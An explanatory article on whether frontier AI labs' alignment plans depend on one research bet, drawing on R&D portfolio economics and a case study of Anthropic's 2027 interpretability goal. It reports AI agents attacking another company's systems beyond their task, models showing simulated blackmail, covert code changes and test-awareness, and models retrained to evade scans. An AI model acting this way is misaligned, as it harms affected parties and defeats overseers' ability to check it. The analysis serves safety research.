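# Single research bets and hedged portfolios in frontier AI labs' alignment plans

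## What does it mean for an alignment plan to rest on one bet?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Alignment is the work of getting such a model to pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is observing it and when it is more capable than they are. Alignment concerns a model's motives, not its competence, so an aligned model can try to do what people ask and still be too inept to do it, as the news site Transformer explained in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

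Frontier AI labs publish plans for keeping their models aligned as the models become more capable. These plans draw on several unfinished lines of research. A plan rests on one bet when its argument for safety depends on one particular line succeeding in time.

### Why no current method guarantees alignment

Developers design the training process that produces a model. In training, a computer adjusts an enormous number of the model's internal values, step by step, until the model's outputs score well. The resulting mechanisms are whatever happened to score well, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers almost never understand them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind*.

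Pachocki sees the central difficulty as generalization, or how a model applies what it learned in training to situations that were not in its training. More capable models encounter more of these situations. No satisfactory theory predicts what they will do in them, and he doubts that researchers can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Good behaviour on familiar tasks is therefore evidence of alignment but far from proof.

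The gap showed in a 2026 test, when a group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. According to Pachocki, the agents respected the boundary against manipulating people into giving them access. But they ignored the broader principle of staying within their task. OpenAI learned from the agents' behaviour during the incident that training had worked for the first rule but not the second.

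Some researchers think the problem is closer to solved than this suggests. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso explains that he left his safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough. He argues that models gain a good understanding of human values from their training text, and that they improve gradually enough for developers to fail many times and learn from each failure. The second half of that argument holds only if developers can notice the failures and survive them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this will last, which is that developers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people, and those models' misbehaviour is often easy to catch.

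Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only methods that can "nudge" models towards better behaviour.

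### The main research agendas

A research agenda is a sustained line of work that develops one idea for achieving alignment or checking for it. Five agendas recur in the labs' plans.

The most widely used alignment method is training on feedback or written principles. People or other AI models grade what a model does, often against a document the labs call a constitution or a spec, and training makes behaviour that earns high grades more likely. Pachocki considers this very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the graders covered.

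Scalable oversight is research on helping people judge work that they could not check alone. One approach splits a hard question into parts that a person can assess. Another has two models argue for opposing answers while a person decides between them. This research has made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such a procedure in production.

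Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. They break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test it. A working method might improve safety by exposing a dangerous aim that isn't visible in the model's behaviour. Even breaking the network into components is hard, because a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that the field still needed considerable progress on most of its goals.

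Behavioural testing studies a model from the outside. Testers put the model in staged situations and observe what it does, sometimes also reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic has automated part of this with a tool, Petri, which searches for deception and similar failures. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* lists simulated blackmail and covert changes to code among the behaviours that the company's experiments have elicited. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

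The last agenda, automated alignment research, would hand much of the work to AI systems. Jan Leike, who leads a team at Anthropic, told Transformer that building a model as good as people at alignment research, and more trustworthy, is a "much easier" problem than directly aligning systems smarter than people. So far the evidence covers tasks with a clear score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) addresses ten known failures, each measurable with public benchmarks or auditing tools, and warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. The worry with open-ended research is that AI systems that aren't trying to sabotage it will still produce convincing papers with systematic errors that nobody notices.

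Some of these agendas are meant to make models safer and others to find out how safe they are, a distinction that Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) drew early on. A lab can make a model safer without knowing it, and then it has no grounds for releasing the model. Pachocki considers the ability to validate alignment techniques arguably more important at present than the techniques themselves. So a plan may well depend on a line of research that checks whether models are safe but doesn't directly change how they behave.

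### Portfolio, safeguards and fallback

People discussing how well a lab has spread its risk often fail to distinguish between its research, the protections on its current products, and what it intends to do if the research fails.

A portfolio is the set of agendas that a lab pursues at the same time, dividing its people and computing power among them. Anthropic adopted the term in 2023, reasoning that nobody knew how hard alignment would be. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and the company's role is to gather the evidence and warn others so they can stop dangerous systems from being built.

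Anthropic's portfolio is diversified across scenarios, but within the harder part of the intermediate scenario, the company called success at interpretability "our best bet". A portfolio can look broad overall and still depend heavily on one agenda in the circumstances where alignment research matters most.

Safeguards are protections on a particular model in use, such as filters on its output, monitors on its actions and limits on what it can access. Defense in depth means using several safeguards on one system, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Labs tend to describe this work in separate documents. For example, the catalogue *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind's public alignment agenda and its risk management framework as separate entries.

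A fallback is what a lab will do if the research it depends on has not succeeded by the time it is needed. For example, the lab might keep a model internal or stop training larger ones. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Research can improve the first two, but someone still has to decide to hold a model back, however diverse the lab's research is.

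A lab can fund varied research and use several safeguards while its plan for the next model rests on one bet. Suppose a lab employs 100 alignment researchers: 30 on interpretability, 30 on training methods, 20 on scalable oversight and 20 on behavioural testing. It runs its current model behind filters, an automated monitor and strict access limits. The lab is now preparing a far more capable model, which its managers expect to recognise tests, be able to evade the monitor, and do work that people cannot check even with help. Their case for releasing it rests entirely on the claim that researchers searched the model for hidden aims with interpretability tools and found none. The managers have written nothing about what they will do if the tools are not ready.

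A rival lab puts 80 of its 100 researchers on interpretability. It has also committed to training no more capable model until the tools pass an agreed trial, and an outside auditor enforces that commitment. Its research is concentrated in one area, but it has a fallback. If the tools never work, the lab falls behind commercially but does not release a model that it cannot vouch for.

### The removal test

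One can tell these two labs apart by imagining the plan without one of its agendas and asking whether the safety argument still holds. A safety argument is a structured case, built from claims and evidence, that a model's risk is acceptably low. To run the test, one lists the claims and the evidence for each, strikes out everything the chosen agenda was going to supply, and checks whether what remains still supports the conclusion.

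Striking out a research agenda also means striking out any evidence that depends on it. For example, a lab may trust its behavioural tests only because interpretability tools indicate that the model did not recognise them as tests. Without interpretability, the lab loses the behavioural evidence too, even though it lists the two as separate lines of work.

A research agenda is a plan's central bet if its failure would leave the argument for safety without adequate support. A hedge is an agenda or measure that still works in the cases where the central bet fails. A second method can perform well in general and still not be a hedge, because it may share a failure mode with the main method and miss the same models.

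A plan can also survive the test through its fallback, since a lab that does not build the dangerous model does not need to show that the model is safe. This works only when the lab knows that its bet has failed. Interpretability tools that plainly do not work will trigger the rival lab's promise, but if the tools pass the trial and then report a clean result on a misaligned model, nothing triggers it and only a hedge can help. Anthropic acknowledged something close to this in 2023, when it wrote that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

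If a lab's public documents don't contain a complete safety argument, an outsider has to rely on indirect signs that its plan rests on one bet. Four signs are worth looking for.

1. **Share of resources.** One agenda takes a large part of the researchers and computing power. Taken alone this is weak evidence, as the rival lab shows.
2. **Place in the safety argument.** The claims that matter most depend on one agenda. This is the closest of the four to the test itself. Pachocki, for instance, names monitoring of the chain of thought as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked, and adds that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is diminishing.
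3. **A date.** The lab expects the agenda to deliver by a certain time, as Anthropic did in April 2025 when it set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027.
4. **No stated consequence of missing the date.** The lab does not specify what it would delay, restrict or abandon if the deadline passed.

The third and fourth signs are related, because a deadline is the start of a fallback only if missing it has a consequence. Otherwise the lab can carry on as if the research had been completed. A lab's use of the word "bet" is weak evidence that its plan rests on one. Anthropic described its research plans in 2023 as "short-term bets" that it was prepared to alter, and a bet that a lab can drop without weakening its case for safety is not a central one.

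### Why dates matter

An alignment agenda supports a plan only if it matures before models become dangerous without it, with enough time left to apply it to those models. Ordinary science has no such deadline, and a proof or a drug that takes ten years longer than hoped is still useful. An interpretability method that becomes reliable in 2030 may be a fine achievement, but it comes too late for a plan that needed it in 2028.

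That makes the speed of capability progress part of the bet. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that labs must slow capability growth so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

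Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, thinks that is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from aligning superintelligence with high confidence, even allowing for the speedup that labs hope to get from AI. Both estimates are personal judgments, and no experiment has yet shown which is right. The difference matters for a lab with a central bet, because a modest delay could rescue an agenda that is running a year late if Amodei is right, but would leave the lab with an unfinished method and a more dangerous model if Lifland is.

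A lab also cannot gain much of this time by itself, because holding back its own models does not delay when competitors reach the same capability. Pachocki says that OpenAI will hold back its models as needed, but he also wants safety standards that bind every developer.

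## When does concentrating research beat spreading it?

A lab that does not know which alignment agenda will work can sometimes do better by putting everything into one. Most investors spread their money, but a lab's position is different because it may need only one of its agendas to succeed, while an investor earns the sum of the returns on a portfolio.

### Why research is unlike a stock portfolio

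Suppose an investor has $100, and every company on offer is equally likely to double in value or go bankrupt. The expected result is $100 whether the investor puts all the money into one company or $50 into each of two unrelated companies. Splitting the money reduces the chance of losing everything from a half to a quarter, and reduces the chance of ending with $200 by the same amount. Diversification therefore makes the result steadier without lowering the expected return.

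The values of parallel projects on one problem cannot be added together in this way. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) values two competing projects at whichever result is better, because society gains nothing from a second, inferior way of making the same product. Similarly, if a lab needs one reliable method of aligning its models and two agendas succeed, the second adds much less than the first, though it may still be useful as a safeguard.

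A lab that will use only its best result can ignore the rest, so an agenda that usually fails but occasionally does very well may be worth more to it than a dependable, mediocre one. A cautious investor would often choose the dependable one.

Unlike the return on shares, a research agenda's chance of success may also not be proportional to the money put into it. An investor who buys $50 of shares instead of $100 earns half as much, but an agenda with half its budget might keep nearly all of its chance of success, or almost none.

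### The chance that at least one agenda succeeds

Let p_i be the probability that agenda i succeeds. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the agendas. Agendas that share a weakness do worse than this formula predicts.

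Suppose one agenda would succeed with probability 0.5 if it received the full budget. If the budget were instead split equally among three agendas, each with an independent 0.3 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, so spreading the budget would be better. If each agenda had only a 0.1 chance, that probability would fall to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and it would be better to fund the single agenda.

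Splitting the budget equally among three independent agendas matches a single bet with a 0.5 chance of success if each agenda has a chance of about 0.206. This is more than a third of 0.5 because more than one agenda may succeed, and the lab gains nothing from the extra successes. If the chance of success were proportional to funding, each agenda would have a chance of about 0.167, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be only 0.421. Independence alone therefore does not justify spreading. The first third of an agenda's budget must also raise its chance of success clearly more than the last third does.

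Whether concentrating research beats spreading it depends largely on the agenda's minimum useful scale, the number of people and amount of computing power below which it has little chance of working. A team may need enough computing power to experiment on a frontier model, or enough engineers to build its tools, before it can produce anything a lab could rely on. Dividing a budget into pieces smaller than this wastes most of it. But a lab may be able to avoid this by funding fewer agendas rather than just one. If a third of the budget gives an agenda a 0.1 chance of working but half gives it 0.3, funding two agendas gives a 0.51 chance that at least one works, slightly better than the single bet.

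The choice between concentrating and spreading research is hardest when the alignment budget is fixed, but a lab's managers can increase that budget. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of the five labs it compares. Such a lab could move people from other work and fund a second agenda at full scale. If each agenda had an independent 0.5 chance of success, this would raise the chance of at least one success from 0.5 to 0.75.

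In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Keeping danger below a strict limit requires a minimum stock of safety knowledge before the deadline. A regulator can therefore guarantee both the limit and the deadline only if it knows that safety research is productive enough to reach that minimum in time. A lab dividing its budget has the same problem, since it cannot tell whether a third of the money buys a 0.3 or a 0.1 chance.

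### Running projects side by side

Economists began studying this choice during the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to decide how many competing designs to pay for. Nelson (1959), working at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

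*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) re-examined a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, the test reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops one good design if it finds any, and otherwise a poor one.

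The formula above gives a 0.4 chance of finding at least one good design with one prototype, 0.64 with two and 0.784 with three. Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one on average, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. A third prototype saves more time but raises the expected cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three is the best number.

Scherer pointed out that this comparison omits the option of building the prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With at most three attempts, this strategy is the cheapest and the slowest. The last column below applies the same assumptions to a fixed deadline of 40 months.

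| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Chance of finishing within 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58.0 months | 40% |
| Two in parallel | $88 million | 50.8 months | 64% |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | 78% |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | 40% |

The deadline removes the benefit of trying designs in sequence, because only the first attempt can finish in time. Building three prototypes in parallel nearly doubles the chance of success and costs about 13% more than trying them in sequence.

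Nelson's example shows that duplication can be worthwhile even when the buyer discards all but one result. It does not settle the question for alignment, where two of its assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that even a poor design eventually flies, but an alignment agenda may never work, which makes the loss from choosing badly larger and strengthens the case for parallel research. It also assumes that a flight test reliably separates good designs from poor ones. Alignment has no equally trustworthy test for models more capable than today's, so a lab could end up with three candidate methods and no sound way to choose among them.

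### Choosing what to try first

A lab that has time to try agendas in sequence must decide which to try first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a general version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and known odds for the reward inside. The searcher opens them one at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps only the best reward found.

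His example is a company choosing between two technologies. Alpha costs 15, takes one period to develop, and saves the company either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the company should start with omega, stopping if it succeeds and developing alpha if it fails. That plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

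The general rule gives each box a reservation price, the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If delay costs nothing, the reservation price z of a box with cost c and uncertain reward x satisfies

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

A box's reservation price, z, is the value at which the cost of opening the box equals the average amount by which its reward would exceed z, counting shortfalls as zero. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation price first and stops when the best reward so far exceeds every remaining price. In the example, the prices are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha after allowing for interest. Weitzman proved that no other strategy does better under his assumptions.

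The rule favours risky projects because it ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. This advantage shrinks when every project either fails or delivers the same reward, because the rule then reduces to starting with the project that has the highest probability of success per dollar. A lab that only needs one agenda to work should therefore start there, and should prioritise long shots only if they would deliver something better, such as a method that keeps working on much more capable models.

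Weitzman warned that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The omissions he lists include parallel search, correlated rewards, projects that can be abandoned halfway, and a binding time limit, all of which are present in alignment research. The time limit alone can reverse the answer in his example, because a company that can develop only one technology should choose alpha.

*A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deadline can make the rule almost worthless. In one version of its example, two boxes each have a 1% chance of containing 100. Otherwise the first contains 1 and the second contains nothing. Both cost about 0.99 to open, but the second is very slightly cheaper, which gives it the higher reservation price. The first box is available only in the first round. Someone following the rule opens the second box,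 loses access to the first, and earns about 0.01 on average, whereas opening the first box would have earned 1. The paper also gives a method that accounts for deadlines and whose average earnings are always at least half of the best achievable.

A lab with little time has to consider when an agenda must start as well as how promising it is. An agenda that needs five years has to begin five years before the lab needs its results, even if another one looks slightly better today. In its plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind defers some research because it expects that AI progress will not usually involve large sudden jumps, so it can foresee the relevant risks and still have time to develop protections. Deferring research is a reasonable way to save effort if the work is quick, but it is riskier for work that takes years no matter how many people join.

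A lab that has no time to try agendas one after another must choose them all at once. Chade and Smith (2006) studied this problem in *Simultaneous Search*, giving a firm in a technology race as one example. They solve it by picking the option with the highest expected value, then repeatedly adding whichever option most improves the set, and stopping when the next addition is not worth its cost.

The best pair is not always the two options that look best separately. Suppose technology A works with probability 0.1 and is worth 1, B works with probability 0.9 and is worth 0.5, and C always works and is worth 0.48. C and B have the highest individual expected values. But if a lab uses only the best technology that works, C and A together are worth 0.532, while C and B are worth only 0.498, because B adds little to what C already provides. A lab with a dependable but limited method may therefore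 gain more from an ambitious long shot than from a second method of the same kind. But Chade and Smith give each option a fixed price and a fixed chance, so their result helps a lab choose agendas only after it has decided how large each one must be.

### The case for concentrating

The strongest reason to concentrate is that some research takes a long time however many people work on it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, so hiring more people can't shorten the whole job to less than 25 years. If such an AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal,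 even if researchers complete all 900 divisible person-years in exchange.

Soares expects work based on observing models' behaviour to be relatively easy to divide, and work that requires new concepts to be hard to divide. On this view, a lab that repeatedly moves its people between agendas will never complete the long steps in any of them.

He has also argued that alignment researchers do not "stack". Each person with a promising vision tends to start a new path instead of extending somebody else's, so adding people to the field does not speed up progress. In his crude model, every vision would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study along its own path. Adding a tenth vision would therefore not bring success any sooner than 30 years after the first one began. If only 20 years remain, every p_i in the formula is zero, and the chance of success stays at zero however many paths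 are added.

One of several objections to the model is that paths differ in length, so a field that tries enough of them has a good chance of finding a short one. If each path independently has a 10% chance of taking 5 years and otherwise takes 30, pursuing ten at once gives a 65% chance of a success within 5 years. One commenter who likes this argument adds that it fails if even the shortest possible path takes longer than the time available.

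Another reply accepts that researchers do not build on one another's work but denies that this is a mistake. There are many possible approaches, and most people do good work only when they follow their own intuition, so assigning them to someone else's vision might add little. Others partly blame the field's culture, because inventing a new framework is more enjoyable and earns more credit than improving an old one. A more moderate view is that a young field should explore widely, then concentrate on whatever looks best.

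Which side is right depends on how long the shortest successful path is, and nobody has good evidence about that. A lab can also act on Soares's complaint more easily than the field can. Independent researchers choose their own topics, but a lab's managers can put 30 people on one agenda and have them share code, data and results. If researchers can build on each other's work at all, a lab is a good place to do it, so a lab has more reason to concentrate its research than the field as a whole does.

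A large team may also reach a critical mass that small teams never do. Dasgupta and Maskin generally favor parallel research, but they conclude that society should pursue only one project if increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification. Interpretability could plausibly be such a case, since tools built for one experiment make the next one easier. A single priority also simplifies management, because when two teams want the same computing power, everybody knows which has the stronger claim.

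Shared tools can also favour running several agendas. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) studies searches in which opening a group of boxes has a set-up cost. In one example, the set-up costs 10, each box costs 1, and the searcher keeps only the larger prize. Box A has a 10% chance of containing 100, and box B always contains 9. On average, opening A alone loses 1 and opening B alone loses 2, but opening both together earns 6.1. If one set of model-analysis tools or test environments can serve several agendas, the cost of building it is likewise a reason to run them together.

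AI systems that do research might loosen some of these constraints. A lab that can run thousands of them will finish divisible work quickly, and steps that must happen in order will become the main limit on its progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines how far such limits could slow research after automation. But it notes that AI systems may improve in judgment much faster than people do, which could shorten those sequential steps.

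### The case for spreading

The main argument for spreading research is that experts are often wrong about which approach will work. In the atomic bomb project, for example, US authorities in 1942 supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, experts considered centrifuges one of the two best options. Less than a year later, the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant because the method had proved intractable. If they had backed only centrifuges, they would have lost much of a year in a wartime race.

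The example has limits as a guide for AI labs. The US government could pay for several approaches at full scale, so it did not have to consider whether a fifth of the money would be enough for each. Success was also easy to verify, because a working method produced material that chemists could weigh and test.

Even agendas that fail can be useful. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) lists three benefits of parallel work: protection against a bad outcome, better information, and the ability to keep options open. The last two can be large. Suppose the 0.5 chance in the earlier example is the chance that an agenda is sound, and that a serious effort will succeed on a sound agenda but no effort will succeed on an unsound one. If testing an agenda takes a tenth of the budget, a lab can test three and spend the remaining 70% on a sound one, if there is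 one. If 70% is enough to finish the work, the lab's chance of success is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

This changes what minimum useful scale means, because a team too small to have much chance of finishing an agenda may still be large enough to find out whether the agenda deserves more money. A small team also makes it easier for the lab to switch agendas later, since a lab cannot quickly expand a line of work that none of its staff understand. The calculation that gave 0.271 leaves out both benefits because it assumes the three small teams are the lab's final allocation.

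A lab can get most of the benefit of reconsidering its allocation without doing so constantly. Scherer calculated the best plans for projects that each have a 1% chance of success. Splitting the work into two rounds, with the second going ahead only if the first failed, was substantially more profitable than doing everything at once. Three or four rounds added little. Dughmi and colleagues found that a searcher who fixes the groups of boxes in advance can still obtain at least half as much as one who regroups them after every result. One review may therefore be enough, if it happens while the lab still has time to act on it.

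If unsound agendas pass an early test on current models, the lab will confidently switch to one of them, and the 0.875 in the example is too optimistic. Spreading has the clearest advantage when agendas can fail early and visibly, and less of one when they all look promising until they are tried on the final, most capable model.

### Whose portfolio matters?

A lab that concentrates its research might still belong to a well-diversified field. If one company specialises in interpretability, another in scalable oversight, and universities in theory, the field has both variety and teams large enough to be useful.

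Labs and outside researchers have different strengths. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that labs are well placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It says outsiders have an important role in conceptual and "uncorrelated" work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped scaling. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The fund has raised £27 million from backers that also include Anthropic and Microsoft, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its first grants cover fields from mathematics to economics.

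Most of these grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, which may be plenty for a theorist but would not pay for a large experimental programme on frontier models. An agenda that needs such a programme will probably happen inside a lab or not at all, so outside funding cannot fill every gap in the labs' own research.

The labs' specialities also may not differ. Dasgupta and Maskin found that competing teams choose projects that are too similar when the winner takes most of the reward. Each team wants to be the one that solves the problem, although society benefits equally whichever team does. Mandler (2011) identified a related bias. Scientists who each pick the project with the highest expected value prefer small variations on existing work to new lines of research that would produce more value in the long run, partly by making further projects possible.

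Secrecy has mixed effects. Mandler suggests that less communication can help by keeping scientists from crowding into the same topics. But Akcigit and Liu (2013) point out in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* that firms benefit when their competitors pursue a dead end, so they have little reason to reveal the ones they have found. Rivals then waste time repeating the failure. This is especially harmful in alignment, because a lab that keeps a failed safety method to itself may leave a competitor relying on it.

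A lab also needs to know what others are working on before it can leave the rest of the research to them. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* said that the field had almost no common knowledge of who was working on what, or of what people had abandoned and why. According to a forum post titled *PSA*, people often overestimate how much of the AI safety community works on alignment, and little research is indisputably about how to align superintelligence. If that is right, a lab that specialises may be counting on work that nobody is doing.

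Even a successful outside research agenda helps only if the lab can and will adopt it in time. The lab may need to reproduce the result on its own models, adapt its training process, and find computing power for the method and staff who understand it. It may also have to delay a release. OpenAI's grant pays for research but does not commit the company to using what the researchers find.

Suppose a lab's own agenda has a 0.5 chance of success and two outside agendas have a 0.3 chance each. If the lab would adopt any success immediately, the formula gives it a 0.755 chance of having at least one working method. If it would adopt an outside success in time only once in three attempts, each outside agenda has a 0.1 chance of giving the lab a method it can use, and the total falls to 0.595. The lab can improve its chance of adopting outside work in time, without running the agendas itself, by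 giving outside researchers access to its models and keeping a few staff who could apply the results.

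## Did Anthropic stake its plan on interpretability by 2027?

In April 2025, Anthropic set a 2027 deadline for its interpretability research. The company did not make its whole plan depend on meeting it, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered no other reliable way to catch a model that deceives its testers. Anthropic has since set a more modest interpretability goal, retired that goal, and moved the team towards more immediate work, while the company's need for interpretability has grown.

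### The goal and its dates

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published on 24 April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He included this goal in a list of ways to speed up the field and gave no intermediate milestones. Gülen (2025) reported it the next day in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, but the word "decode" overstated the goal. Decoding a model would mean understanding how it works, whereas a test can detect a fault without explaining the rest of the system.

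"By 2027" could mean by the start of the year or by the end of it. As of early December 2026, that leaves Anthropic either less than four weeks or almost 13 months.

Amodei's forecasts are hard to reconcile with either date. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both arrived as early as he thought likely, the powerful AI would come three or four years before the method. The 2027 goal fits these forecasts only if Anthropic meant to beat its chief executive's prediction by more than two years, or if the goal was for something easier, such as diagnosing most problems in ordinary models. Amodei did not say which he meant.

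Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features, internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the 30 million were perhaps 3% of the total. Researchers had also traced, largely by hand, a few circuits, which are groups of features that together carry out steps in the model's reasoning. He expected there to be millions of circuits. He was optimistic because progress had been fast. A year earlier, nobody could identify features or trace circuits in such a model.

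The essay also doesn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems". To know that a tool finds most of a model's problems, one has to know how many there are, and nobody knows that for a real model. Researchers can get around this by planting problems. In an exercise that Amodei described, a "red team" gave a model an alignment flaw and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. But success on planted flaws predicts success on natural ones only if the natural ones are about as easy to find.

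"Reliably" doesn't specify how many false alarms are acceptable, and a tool that raised an alarm about every model would never miss a bad one. "Most" counts every problem equally. If a model has nine minor faults and one hidden intention to sabotage its developers, a tool that finds only the nine faults has detected most of the model's problems, but the model is still not safe to release.

### What the "brain scan" was for

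In the long run, Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of faults in a frontier model. He wanted it to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and the model's general strengths and weaknesses. Much as doctors use an MRI scan, developers would use it to diagnose a problem, treat the problem with further training, and scan again to see whether the treatment had worked.

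Amodei thought such scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. He gave the example of models at AI Safety Level 4, a tier in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling increasingly dangerous systems. This comes close to making interpretability part of the safety argument, but Amodei called this role only "likely" and did not promise to withhold a model that nobody had scanned.

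In a footnote, Amodei explained why the scan would be worth more than another behavioural test. Training may reward a model for appearing aligned, so good behaviour afterwards may not show that it is aligned. He compared interpretability to a test set, the examples developers keep out of training to get an unbiased measure of what a model has learned. He therefore argued that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on the output of interpretability tools, because the model could learn to produce good readings without being aligned. He also advised against using the scan too many times to guide changes during one training run, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training.

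Retraining models that fail a scan can reduce the number of misaligned models while making a clean scan less reliable. Suppose 50 of 100 models are misaligned, and a scan catches 40 of them without flagging any aligned ones. Of the 60 that pass, 10 are misaligned, so a model with a clean scan has a 17% chance of being misaligned. The developers then retrain the 40 that failed. Half become aligned, and the other half stay misaligned but now evade the scan. All 100 models then pass and 30 are misaligned, so the chance that a model with a clean scan is misaligned has risen to 30%.

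The diagnose-and-treat cycle in the essay's main text is in tension with the footnote. If a lab uses interpretability tools heavily to repair its models, the same tools will give it weaker evidence when it decides whether to release those models.

### A central bet or one tool among several?

Parts of the essay support reading the goal as a central bet. Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how powerful AI works, because he expected it to be highly autonomous and central to the economy and national security. He also doubted the main alternative, looking for deception by interacting with models. Anthropic does this, but he compared it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

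According to another footnote, Anthropic's possible fallback of slowing down also depended on interpretability. Amodei doubted that companies would slow down to address a risk, given AI's economic value, but thought it "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. If the research failed, Anthropic would therefore lose both its best check on deceptive models and the evidence most likely to persuade anyone to stop building them.

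Events have since weakened the second half of that argument. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. People did not need to see inside the agents to be alarmed by what they had done. But interpretability may still be the most likely way to get a warning about a model that has not yet misbehaved.

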